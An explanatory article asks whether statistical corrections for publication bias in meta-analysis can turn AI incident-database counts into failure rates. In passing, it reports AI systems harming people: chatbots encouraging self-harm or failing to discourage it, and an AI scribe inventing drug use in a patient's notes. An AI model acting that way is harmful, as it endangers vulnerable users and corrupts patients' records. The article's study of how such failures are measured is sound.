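# Correcting AI incident databases for unreported failures with publication-bias methods

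## What AI incident databases record and what a failure rate requires

AI incident databases are public catalogues of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm, allegedly contributed to it, or nearly did. Their entries range from fatal crashes of self-driving cars to false sentences in a patient's medical notes. The people who compile them borrowed the idea from fields such as aviation and computer security, where engineers study past failures to avoid repeating them. Policymakers, journalists and researchers now use the catalogues as evidence of how AI fails.

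AI incident databases contain only the failures that somebody noticed, attributed to AI and made public, so we cannot tell from the number of entries alone how often AI systems fail. Researchers who combine the results of many studies face a similar problem, called publication bias, because journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. Since the 1980s, statisticians have developed methods to correct for unpublished studies. Whether the same methods could correct AI incident counts for unreported failures depends on what the databases contain and what else is needed to calculate a failure rate from a count of entries. A failure rate here means the number of true failures, reported or not, divided by exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held.

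### Four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Outside contributors submit the material, mostly news articles they happened to read. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named people. Editors then decide which events qualify as incidents. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), they check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Deliberate misuse qualifies as well as malfunction. Each article is a "report" and each event gets one incident number, so ten articles about one crash make ten reports and one incident.

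The AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. In September its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697, but the numbering is not an exact count because editors retire duplicates. One incident can also cover many failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID has a single entry for the scandal, though an editor could equally have opened one for each family.

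The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in an OECD catalogue of tools. Anyone can propose an event through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC reviews the proposals and is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies where people could not see how a system worked. Each entry covers one incident or controversy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers only an event that "becomes public". Under that definition, a failure that nobody publicised was never an incident, so its absence is not a gap in AIAAIC's data. The repository holds at least 1,478 entries, the number used in *When AI Fails, What's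 Next?* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses almost no human submissions. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. Each entry is one such group of articles. An article that appears more than four days after the first coverage is likely to end up as a separate entry, so one event can be counted more than once. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They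 found 77 matching entries, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

AIM is also by far the largest of the four. In spring 2026 it had 14,530 entries, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The OECD showed a total of about 17,629 in mid-September, and OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 on 1 December. Between those two dates it grew by about 24 entries a day, which falls between the two daily averages on the OECD's methodology page (about 10 and about 30). Many entries are not failures in any sense. The newest hazards on 1 December included a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

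Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these three databases as they stood in September 2026. They dropped AIM entries without actual harm, merged duplicates, and arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016: 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together and another 6,129 from AIM. (How far such lists overlap is itself a clue to what all of them missed.)

The Agent Incident Registry, new in 2026, is narrower. It covers AI agents, systems that act through software tools or machinery with some authority of their own. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including the older databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, the press and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. One record can be an event, a whole attack campaign, or a vulnerability that a researcher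 demonstrated and nobody exploited. Only 184 of the 487 involve realised harm. The mix depends heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved realised harm, but the share rises to 31% without the records from a single security researcher's website. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to calculate failure rates because nobody counted the agent runs in which nothing went wrong, and a search of public sources cannot show how many failures stayed private.

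### Six filters between a failure and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must be created and survive. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

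Some AI failures are mild, such as when an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, adds a false statement to a patient's file. One Australian patient told the broadcaster ABC in 2026 that a scribe had invented illegal drug use, and her story became incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most errors of this kind probably go undetected because the doctor skims the note and the patient never reads it. Someone who does notice the false statement may attribute it to human error. A doctor who deletes it without reporting it leaves no record of the error. A clinic that does keep a record has little reason to tell a reporter, and a short item in a local paper may never reach an AIID contributor. Even if a contributor submits the error, the AIID's editors may reject it, since they normally exclude errors that stay in private drafting and have no consequences.

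A crash in which a driverless car kills a pedestrian gets into an incident database much more easily. Police attend, the vehicle's logs and the regulator's file record what happened, reporters cover the crash without being prompted, and a death meets every database's definition of harm. People may still dispute attribution, for instance whether the automated system was in control at the moment of impact.

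Mengesha and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their filters, and the ones in this table are only illustrative. Each is the chance that a failure passes that filter if it has passed all the filters above it.

| Filter | False line in medical notes | Fatal driverless-car crash |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Attribution | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Recording | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.01 | 0.90 |
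| Capture by the database | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Within scope | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| All six | 0.0003 | 0.60 |

The bottom row is the reporting probability, the chance that a failure that occurred ends up in the database. It is the product of the six numbers above it because a failure has to pass every filter, and each number is the chance of passing one filter given that the failure passed the earlier ones. The crash has at least an 80% chance at every step, but the database still misses four such crashes in ten. The crash's reporting probability is about 2,000 times that of the false line, so if false lines were 2,000 times as common as fatal crashes, the database would show about equal numbers of each.

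However, severe events can still be filtered out. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. Nobody could have overlooked the attack, but the AIID's entry for it cites a news report from September 2026, when the case came to trial and the indictment described how the man had used ChatGPT in his planning. Without a detail like that, even an attempted murder would not be attributed to AI. Delays are also common in less dramatic cases. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date in the database with the date the harm began, where they could find both. The database date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days for a quarter of incidents.

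### Severity and salience

Severity means how much harm an incident did, on some stated scale. Salience means how newsworthy it is for other reasons, such as novelty or a famous company. The two are easily confused because they often go together, but a well-known chatbot that produces a shocking sentence can make headlines without injuring anyone. Mengesha and colleagues describe the opposite case, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The total harm may be large, but no single victim can afford to pursue a case and no journalist writes about it.

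Salience matters this much because outsiders do nearly all the reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Newsrooms therefore mostly decide which incidents get reported, and their interests change over time.

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, sorted the reports in the AIID by topic and year. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. After that, stories about robots declined while those about self-driving cars kept increasing, and by 2019 reporters had turned towards systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. From 2023 generative AI was the dominant topic. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalistic focus. That is plausible,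 though they cannot rule out from their maps that robots failed less often. A dip in reports in 2022 is a clearer example of reports falling without a fall in incidents, because they trace it to limits in the AIID's data collection.

Correcting the counts may require more than knowing exactly how reporting probability rises with severity. Two equally severe failures could still have very different chances of reaching the database, and the same kind of failure could become less likely to reach it as the novelty wore off.

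### From reports to a failure rate

Raw incident counts mix three things, as Mengesha and colleagues point out: how much people use the systems, how often harm occurs per use, and how readily anyone reports it. Written as an equation:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

If people use a system 100 million times in a year and it fails once per million uses, there are 100 failures. If 5% of those failures reach the database, it receives 5 reports on average.

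Suppose an AI system is used 100 million times in a year and fails once per million uses, and 5% of those 100 failures reach an incident database, which records 5 incidents. If the database records 10 the next year, there are several possible explanations. Use may have doubled to 200 million, with the system no less reliable than before. The failure rate may have doubled to two per million, as most people would assume. Or there may still have been only 100 failures, but journalists became more interested and 10% were reported. These changes can also combine. If use quadrupled and the failure rate halved, the count would still rise to 10, even though the system had become twice as safe per use. Chance also plays some part: if reports arrive independently, a database that averages 5 a year will get 10 or more in about 3% of years.

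The reporting probability in the equation is an average over all failures, mild and severe, so it changes with the share that are severe. If 8 of the 100 failures are severe, each with the fatal crash's reporting probability of 0.60, and 92 are mild, each with the false line's 0.0003, the database gets about 5 reports. If 16 are severe, it gets about 10. The average reporting probability has doubled, even though the failure rate and the behaviour of journalists and editors are the same.

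Real figures suggest that the reporting probability can also be extremely small. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of individual cases in the AIID that matched their question rose from two to six. This amounts to roughly one reported case per million failures. The estimate is loose because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and because most of the reported cases are much graver than a typical bad reply. But even if the reporting probability were ten times higher, the AIID would contain fewer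 than one in 50,000 of these failures.

Turned around, the equation shows what a failure rate requires:

failure rate = reports ÷ (exposure × reporting probability)

A database can supply the number of reported failures once someone has removed duplicates and counted the separate failures in each entry. Exposure and reporting probability must come from other sources, such as companies, surveys or the records that some laws require firms to file. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

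### Meta-analysis and publication bias

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of the same question. Suppose twenty hospitals have each tested the same drug. Some trials had a few dozen patients and others had thousands, and their results disagree. A meta-analyst computes one overall estimate from all the trials, which is usually more precise than the estimate from any single trial.

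To do that, the analyst first puts every result on a common scale. The resulting number, called the effect size, measures how large a difference the study found. If 60% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it, the effect size is 10 percentage points. Some questions need a different scale, such as a ratio of two risks.

The standard error is how far that number would typically fall from the truth by chance alone. For a trial like this one, with 100 patients in each group, it is about 7 percentage points, so a useless drug could easily seem to help by 7 points. With 10,000 patients in each group, it is about 0.7 points. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when it is about two standard errors or more from zero, which is about 14 points in the small trial. The pooled estimate usually weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard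 error, so the large trial counts 100 times as much as the small one. If the small trial found a benefit of 10 points and the large one a benefit of 2, the pooled estimate is about 2.1.

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects its chance of being published. If the drug does nothing and 1,000 teams each run the small trial, about 25 of them will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If journals publish only those 25, the published trials will show an average benefit of roughly 16 points for a drug that has no effect. Pooling the published trials does not correct the error, and in a way makes it worse, because 25 trials that agree with one another look like strong evidence.

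Underreporting in AI incident databases resembles publication bias in journals. Severe or salient failures are more likely to be reported, just as studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and the false line that a doctor quietly deleted goes unrecorded like a trial left in a drawer. Because the chance of being recorded depends on the failure or result itself, collecting more records does not remove the bias. Meta-analysts have methods that estimate the distortion from the published studies alone, which appeals to AI researchers who have little data beyond the reported incidents. But every published study comes with a standard error that gives some hint of which results are missing, and incident reports contain nothing equivalent. Meta-analysts also usually want the average effect rather than the number of unpublished studies, whereas a failure rate depends directly on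 how many failures went unreported.

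## How selection models correct a meta-analysis

A selection model is a statistical model with two parts. One part describes the results of all studies of a question, and the other describes which of those results are published. The second part is usually a weight function, which relates a study's chance of publication to its result. An analyst fits both parts together to the published studies to estimate the average effect across all studies, including unpublished ones.

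### The weighted density

Suppose researchers run a large number of studies, and let f(z) be the density of their results, the curve whose area over any range gives the share of results in that range. Let w(z) be the chance that a study with result z reaches print. Among all the studies, the density of those that have result z and also reach print is w(z) × f(z). The total area under that product, which statisticians call the normalising constant and which we can label A, is the share of studies that reach print whatever their result. Readers see only those studies, so we divide by A:

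density of published results at z = w(z) × f(z) ÷ A

If w(z) is the same for every result, it cancels against A, and the published results have the same distribution as the full set. Losing studies at random therefore makes a meta-analysis less precise without biasing it, and selection causes bias only when w varies with z.

In a real meta-analysis, f contains unknown quantities, most importantly the mean effect. Analysts usually estimate them by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that would have made the observed results most probable. A standard meta-analysis calculates that probability from f alone, whereas a selection model uses the weighted density.

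*Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem* (Iyengar and Greenhouse, 1988) fits weighted densities this way and compares them with an older technique, the fail-safe sample size, which gives the smallest number of unpublished null results that would overturn a published conclusion but doesn't correct the estimate. The paper also proposes trying families of weight functions to see how much the answer depends on the choice, since nobody observes the true weight function.

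### A worked example

In this example, results are measured in standard errors, the true mean is 1, and results differ from it only by chance. The full set of results therefore follows a normal curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Journals publish every result above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one in five of the rest, so the weights are 1 above the threshold and 0.2 below it.

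About 16.9% of all results exceed 1.96, so A is 0.169 × 1 + 0.831 × 0.2, or about 0.335. The published results average about 1.60, so someone who pools them without correcting for selection overestimates the effect by 60%.

An analyst who sees 100 published results can estimate the true mean without knowing the weights in advance. About 50 of the results lie above 1.96 and average 2.49, while the other 50 average 0.70. If there were no selection and the true mean were 1.60, the average of all 100 results, we would expect about 36 results above the threshold, averaging 2.64, and 64 below it, averaging 1.02. Both observed averages are lower than that. The weight is constant on each side of the threshold, so it doesn't affect the average within each side, and a true mean of 1 reproduces both averages. With a true mean of 1 and no selection, only 17% of results would be significant, but the share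 rises to the observed 50% if significant results are five times as likely to be published. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean and this ratio together.

Halving both weights means that journals publish half of the significant results and a tenth of the others. A also halves, to about 0.167, so w(z) ÷ A is unchanged at every z. The published results therefore have the same distribution, and the corrected mean is still 1, but the same number of published results now comes from twice as many studies.

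| Weights | Significant results: published / conducted | Other results: published / conducted | All studies conducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.2 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 248 | about 299 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 50 / 101 | 50 / 497 | about 597 |

(The entries are rounded separately.) We can't tell from the 100 published results which row is true. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine a single value for it. Here the relative weight of 5 to 1 is identified, but the absolute chance of publication isn't. Since no weight can exceed 1, the number of studies must be at least about 299, but it has no upper limit.

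The mean effect doesn't depend on this missing scale, but a failure rate for AI systems would need the equivalent of the last column.

### Step functions

The weights in the example form a step function, which is constant except for jumps at chosen thresholds. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, made the steps depend on the p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if the true effect were zero. Hedges reasoned that researchers, reviewers and editors all treat more significant results as more conclusive. He combined the steps with a random-effects model, in which the true effect varies from study to study, for instance because the patients differ. Fitting the combined model estimates the mean effect, the variance of the effects and the weights.

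Hedges put the steps at p-values of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, according to *Modelling Publication Bias and p-Hacking* (Moss and De Bin, 2020). Several steps make sense if we know little about the shape of the weight function, but each one adds a weight to estimate. Iyengar and Greenhouse used a single step at 0.05 in one of their models. Moss and De Bin prefer two, at one-sided p-values of 0.025 and 0.05, because many researchers report two-sided tests, and a two-sided 0.05 corresponds to a one-sided 0.025. All of these models fix the weight of the most significant results at 1. Because the overall scale of the weights cancels out, the software needs one fixed weight and estimates the others as multiples of it.

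The analyst calculates A separately for each study, because it depends on the standard error. Suppose a drug's true effect is four standard errors in a large trial and half a standard error in a small one. With weights of 1 and 0.2, A is about 0.98 for the large trial, which will almost certainly produce a significant result, and 0.26 for the small one. The likelihood divides each study's contribution by its own A, so the correction mostly affects small studies, whose results selection can distort most.

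In *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size*, Vevea and Hedges (1995) let the mean effect depend on study characteristics, such as the dose of a drug. Otherwise, a real difference between two kinds of study could look like selection.

Step-function models need a fair number of studies on both sides of each threshold, and many meta-analyses don't have them. In a lecture, Viechtbauer (2020) refitted a ten-study example from Iyengar and Greenhouse, in which three results were significantly positive, six were not significant and one was significantly negative. Relative to the significantly positive results, the nonsignificant ones had an estimated weight of 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.087). The estimate for the negative result was 0.091 (interval 0 to 0.454), based on a single study. For small datasets, the free CRAN package *weightr*, which fits the Vevea–Hedges model, also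 offers a modified version from 2005 in which the analyst chooses the weights beforehand.

Moss and De Bin report that the likelihood of these models can have ridges, which are long runs of very different parameter values that fit the data almost equally well. In the one-sided random-effects version, no procedure can guarantee a confidence interval of finite length. They recommend Bayesian estimation, which uses a prior distribution to keep estimates away from implausible values. This works, but the estimates then depend partly on the prior.

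### What identifies the correction

Even the relative weights aren't identified without further assumptions. We can estimate only the product w(z) × f(z), up to scale, from the published studies, and many pairs of w and f give the same product. If the published results pile up above 1.96, journals may prefer significant results, or they may publish everything and the studies may produce results with that odd distribution. We need to know something about f to rule out the second explanation.

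To separate w, the chance that a result is published, from f, the distribution of all results before selection, a meta-analysis relies mainly on two facts and an assumption. Every study reports a standard error, so we know how much chance alone should spread out its results. Academic convention sets a threshold for significance, so we know roughly where w should jump. The analyst also assumes a distribution for the true effects, usually a normal one. Chance error smooths the distribution of results, so f can't jump suddenly at 1.96, and any sudden jump there among the published results must come from w.

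The assumed distribution is the least reliable of the three. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias* that the central limit theorem, the usual justification for assuming a normal distribution, doesn't apply to variation between true effects, however many studies there are. In their simulations, corrections that assumed normality were very sensitive to departures from it, and distributions with heavier tails reduced the error.

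In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2019) proved that two kinds of data can identify the relative weights without a formula for either w or the distribution of true effects.

Systematic replication can be used to estimate how much journals favor significant results. Suppose a team repeats every study in a set, with samples of the original size, and reports all the outcomes. Without selection, the original and the replication are interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. Imagine 40 pairs of each sort. If journals publish every significant original and a tenth of the insignificant ones, we see 40 pairs of the first sort and only 4 of the second. The ratio, 10, is the relative weight of significant results. Andrews and Kasy extend the argument to replications of a different size.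 The argument requires that publication depend only on the original result. This is plausible when the team commits to its list of studies in advance, but less so when people publish replications to debunk something.

The other source of identification is variation in standard errors. If true effects are independent of the studies' precision, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise added. Selection breaks that pattern because insignificant results go missing, and an imprecise study needs a larger result to reach significance. This method needs no replications, but independence is a strong assumption. It fails, for example, if researchers run small trials when they expect a large effect and large trials when they expect a subtle one.

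Andrews and Kasy then applied simple step functions to three literatures. For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, they used replication data to estimate a weight of 0.029 for insignificant results relative to significant ones, which means significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published. A second estimate, based on the original studies' standard errors instead of the replications, was 0.038. Only 2 of the 18 original confidence intervals included zero, but 12 did after correction. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, although each has a standard error about as large as the estimate itself. The replication team had also picked each paper's most important significant finding, so the weight partly reflects that choice and not only the journals' preferences. A cruder check found only about four times as many results just above the 1.96 significance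 threshold as just below it.

In an analysis of 73 psychology studies, results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that weren't significant even at the 10% level. Correcting for this selection reduced the number of confidence intervals that excluded zero from 62 to 28.

The third literature concerns minimum wages and employment, with 1,000 estimates from 37 studies and no replications. Insignificant results were about 30% as likely to appear as results showing that minimum wages significantly reduce employment. Correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect. The estimated likelihood that results showing a significant *increase* in employment would appear depended on what the analysts assumed about the true effects. With the same data, the relative weight for these results was 0.70 in the main model, 0.23 with normally distributed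 true effects, and 1.17 with an approach that assumed no particular distribution.

The absolute scale cancels in both approaches. Andrews and Kasy call it "both unnecessary for bias corrections and unidentified without data on unpublished results".

Both approaches also assume that journals filter results without changing them. If researchers adjust their analysis until the result crosses the threshold, a practice called p-hacking, the published number is no longer a draw from f. Moss and De Bin show that p-hacking needs a separate model.

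### The Copas model

John Copas and colleagues developed a different kind of selection model around 2000, borrowing from work by the economist James Heckman. They gave each study a hidden propensity to publish, and a study reaches print if its propensity is above zero:

propensity = γ₀ + γ₁ ÷ (standard error) + random error

Here γ₀ sets the overall chance that a study is published, and γ₁, normally positive, raises that chance for more precise studies. The random error has a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ between this error and the chance error in the study's own estimate represents selection on the result. When ρ is zero, large studies may be more likely to be published, but a study's result doesn't affect its chance of publication, so the standard meta-analysis is unbiased. When ρ is positive, a study that happened to overestimate the effect is more likely to be published.

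The size of the bias follows from the properties of the normal curve. Let a stand for γ₀ + γ₁ ÷ (standard error). A published study overestimates the effect on average by

ρ × (standard error) × φ(a) ÷ Φ(a)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ is the area to the left of a, which is also the study's chance of publication. Take ρ = 0.8. A small study with a 10% chance of publication overestimates by about 1.4 of its standard errors if it does reach print, because it needed a lot of luck. A large study with a 99% chance overestimates by only 0.02.

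Maximum likelihood can in principle estimate all five unknowns (γ₀, γ₁, ρ, the mean effect and the variance of the effects), but the likelihood often has a wide plateau and the search fails to converge. Copas and Jian Qing Shi therefore recommended a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst fixes γ₀ and γ₁, estimates the other three, and repeats this over a grid of values for the fixed pair. *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (Almalik, Zhan and van den Heuvel, 2020) describes the usual way to narrow the grid, which is to keep the values of γ₀ and γ₁ that leave no significant remaining link between a study's result and its precision.

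Each pair on the grid also implies a number of unpublished studies. If a published study had a 25% chance of reaching print, it implies about three unpublished ones, so the analyst estimates the total by adding up (1 − chance) ÷ chance over the published studies. The resulting table shows what the effect would be if 5 studies were missing, if 10 were missing, and so on. The analyst still has to decide how many missing studies are plausible.

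The Copas model produces a count, so in a sense it escapes the cancelling scale. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* that all five parameters are identified whenever ρ isn't zero, and they estimate the total number of studies along with the effect. This is possible because the model assumes a specific shape for the propensity. If the chance of publication follows a normal curve exactly, halving every chance gives a curve of a different shape, so the two cases can be told apart. In simulations that followed the model, with 50 studies conducted, their estimates of the total were typically off by about 4 to 9 studies.

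Real data don't come with that guarantee, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that published results contain little information about γ₀ and γ₁. They analysed trials of steroids given to mothers at risk of premature birth. An existing method and their new one both gave an odds ratio of 0.62 for the infant's death, but the existing method estimated that 23 trials had been conducted and the new one estimated 16. The existing method's confidence interval for the total was 7 to 39, with a lower limit below the number of trials already published. Much as in the worked example, the estimated count is unstable despite a stable estimate of the effect, even though the model formally identifies both.

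The accuracy of the corrected effect also depends on whether selection works as Copas assumed. Almalik and colleagues simulated sets of 30 trials modelled on trials of blood-pressure treatment, with a true effect of −0.5, and removed about 30% of the trials by different rules. When they used Copas's own rule, his method missed the true effect by at most 0.12 on average. When journals published all significant results and a random share of the rest, it missed by 0.03 to 0.14. But when the chance of publication rose smoothly with the effect divided by its standard error, it missed by 0.46 to 1.03, so the corrected effect was still two to three times the true one. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 48% to 68% of simulations, rather than 95%.

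That last rule also selected more strongly than the others at the same overall publication rate, so the comparison doesn't separate the form of selection from its strength. Still, journals could realistically behave this way, and an analyst who sees only the published trials would have trouble telling which rule is at work. One response is to calculate the worst bias that a broad class of selection models allows, instead of a single corrected estimate. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

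### Corrections that use trial registries

Medicine can partly recover the missing scale from trial registries. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it in advance, and public registries now list hundreds of thousands of trials. Reviewers can search them for trials that researchers conducted but never published. The results of those trials are missing, but the registry shows how many patients the researchers planned to enrol.

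In the worked example, a registry would show which row of the table is right. If it lists 299 studies, including the 100 published ones, A is 0.335 and the weights are 1 and 0.2. If it lists 597, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. Andrews and Kasy give the likelihood for this case, in which each unpublished study contributes 1 − A, the probability that a study like it stays unpublished.

Huang, Komukai and colleagues (2020) put this into practice in *Using clinical trial registries to inform Copas selection model for publication bias*. They replaced the standard error in the propensity with the square root of the number of patients, because registries record a trial's planned size but can't give a standard error for a trial without results. Each unpublished trial then adds a term to the likelihood for the probability that a trial of its size stays unpublished. If the registry lists eight small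 unpublished trials, values of γ₀ and γ₁ under which small trials are nearly always published become very improbable. The plateau mostly disappears, and the analyst can estimate all five unknowns without a grid.

A simulation tested the registry method on trials with a true effect of −0.25, about 40% of which went unpublished. With 100 trials and large differences between them, the ordinary meta-analysis gave an average estimate of −0.295, the original Copas method −0.262 and the registry method −0.249. The registry method's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the original Copas method. With 15 trials, the registry method's average estimate was still close, at −0.262, but its basic intervals contained the true value only 83% of the time.

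Using a registry can change a meta-analysis's estimate a lot or hardly at all. For tiotropium, a drug for chronic lung disease, Huang and colleagues found 24 published trials and 8 unpublished ones, and the odds ratio for a flare-up moved only from 0.77 to 0.79. For high doses of the heart drug clopidogrel, they found 12 published trials and 3 unpublished ones, yet the odds ratio moved from 0.58 to 0.69. The confidence interval then almost reached 1, the value that means no benefit, and two more cautious versions of the interval went past it.

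Another approach, inverse probability weighting, is easier to work through by hand. It weights each published study by 1 ÷ (its chance of publication), so that each study also represents similar ones that were never published. In the worked example, each significant result counts once and each of the others counts five times, which gives 50 + 250, or about 300 studies with an average result of 1.

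It is difficult to estimate each trial's chance of being published. Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, assume that this chance rises or falls with the trial's result divided by its standard error, according to a formula with one or two unknown parameters. When there are two, they choose values that satisfy two equations. The weights of the published trials must add up to the number of trials known to exist, and the weighted square roots of the published trials' sizes must add up to the sum of the square roots of all the trials' sizes. Both totals come from a trial registry, so the analyst can't set up these equations without one.

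One test of inverse probability weighting used 73 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 50 of which had been published. The FDA also had the results of the other 23, so the corrected estimates could be compared with the effect across all 73 trials. That effect was 0.344 standard deviations, while the published trials alone gave 0.409. Using only the published results and the sizes of the unpublished trials, inverse probability weighting gave between 0.330 and 0.339, depending on the formula.

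That slightly overcorrects the bias. However, an older selection model that used only the 50 published trials came about as close, giving 0.355 and 0.357 with two different formulas, so the registry added little to the estimate of the mean effect in this case. It helped more in simulations, where the older method failed to produce an estimate about 20% of the time and the registry method never failed.

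Even with registry data, the analyst has to choose a formula for a trial's chance of being published. In simulations where that formula was wrong, inverse probability weighting could still be considerably biased, although less so than an ordinary meta-analysis. A registry gives only the size of each unpublished trial, which isn't enough to estimate a flexible weight function with many parameters.

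Huang, Morikawa and colleagues explain that a registry, if it is complete, turns publication bias into an ordinary missing-data problem. In an ordinary problem, such as patients dropping out of a trial, researchers know how many people are missing and something about each of them. Without a registry, nobody knows how many studies there were. *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024), which extends the weighting to comparisons of several treatments at once, assumes that a thorough search finds every unpublished study and that each enrolled as many patients as planned.

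Neither assumption is quite true. Huang, Komukai and colleagues note that no registry covers every relevant trial, that a trial's planned and final sizes sometimes differ, and that registries don't share a common identifier, so matching their entries takes work. A trial that appears in no registry and no journal is missing from the total that the weights must reach, so the method will underestimate how many trials took place.

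## Trim-and-fill and other funnel-plot methods

The selection models above need a formula for how a study's result affects its chance of publication. Simpler methods instead use the shape of a scatter plot called a funnel plot. The best known, trim-and-fill, seems especially appealing for incident databases because it estimates the number of missing studies as well as a corrected average.

### The funnel plot

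A funnel plot has one dot for each study. The horizontal axis gives the study's estimated effect, and the vertical axis gives its precision, with the most precise studies at the top. Precise studies cluster near the true effect because chance has little effect on their estimates, while imprecise ones scatter widely. If nothing is missing, the dots form a roughly symmetrical upside-down funnel. If journals turn down small studies with disappointing results, the bottom left corner is empty.

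A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a treatment that works best in high-risk patients. If small trials mostly recruit such patients, they will find larger effects than big trials even if journals publish everything. Small trials also tend to be of lower quality, which can inflate their results. Meta-analysts therefore use the term "small-study effects" and treat publication bias as one possible cause. *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) helps distinguish the causes by shading the regions of the plot where a result would be statistically significant. If the gap is where results would not be significant, publication bias is the more likely explanation.

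### How trim-and-fill works

Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and Fill*, turned the visual impression into an algorithm. They assume that the full set of studies is symmetrical around the true effect, and that the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme results on one side. If the missing studies are on the left, the steps are:

1. Pool all the studies to find a centre.
2. Measure each study's distance from the centre, and rank the distances from 1 (the closest) to n (the farthest), ignoring direction.
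3. Estimate the number of missing studies from the ranks of those to the right of the centre.
4. Remove that many studies from the far right and pool the rest to find a new centre.
5. Return to step 2 with all the studies and the new centre, and repeat until the estimated number stops changing.
6. Put the removed studies back, add a mirror image of each on the other side of the final centre with the same standard error, and pool everything.

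Duval and Tweedie recommend two estimators for step 3:

L₀ = (4T − n(n + 1)) ÷ (2n − 1)

R₀ = γ − 1

T is the sum of the ranks of the studies to the right of the centre. γ is the number of studies counted inwards from the farthest one until the first one on the left. The method rounds both estimates to the nearest whole number and sets negative values to zero.

L₀ uses all the ranks, which add up to n(n + 1)/2. In a symmetrical set, the sum of the ranks on the right, T, is half that total on average, so 4T − n(n + 1) averages zero. Missing studies on the left raise this value. R₀ uses only the studies farthest from the center. In a symmetrical set, each of these is equally likely to be on either side, so a long run on the right is as unlikely as an equally long run of heads in coin tosses.

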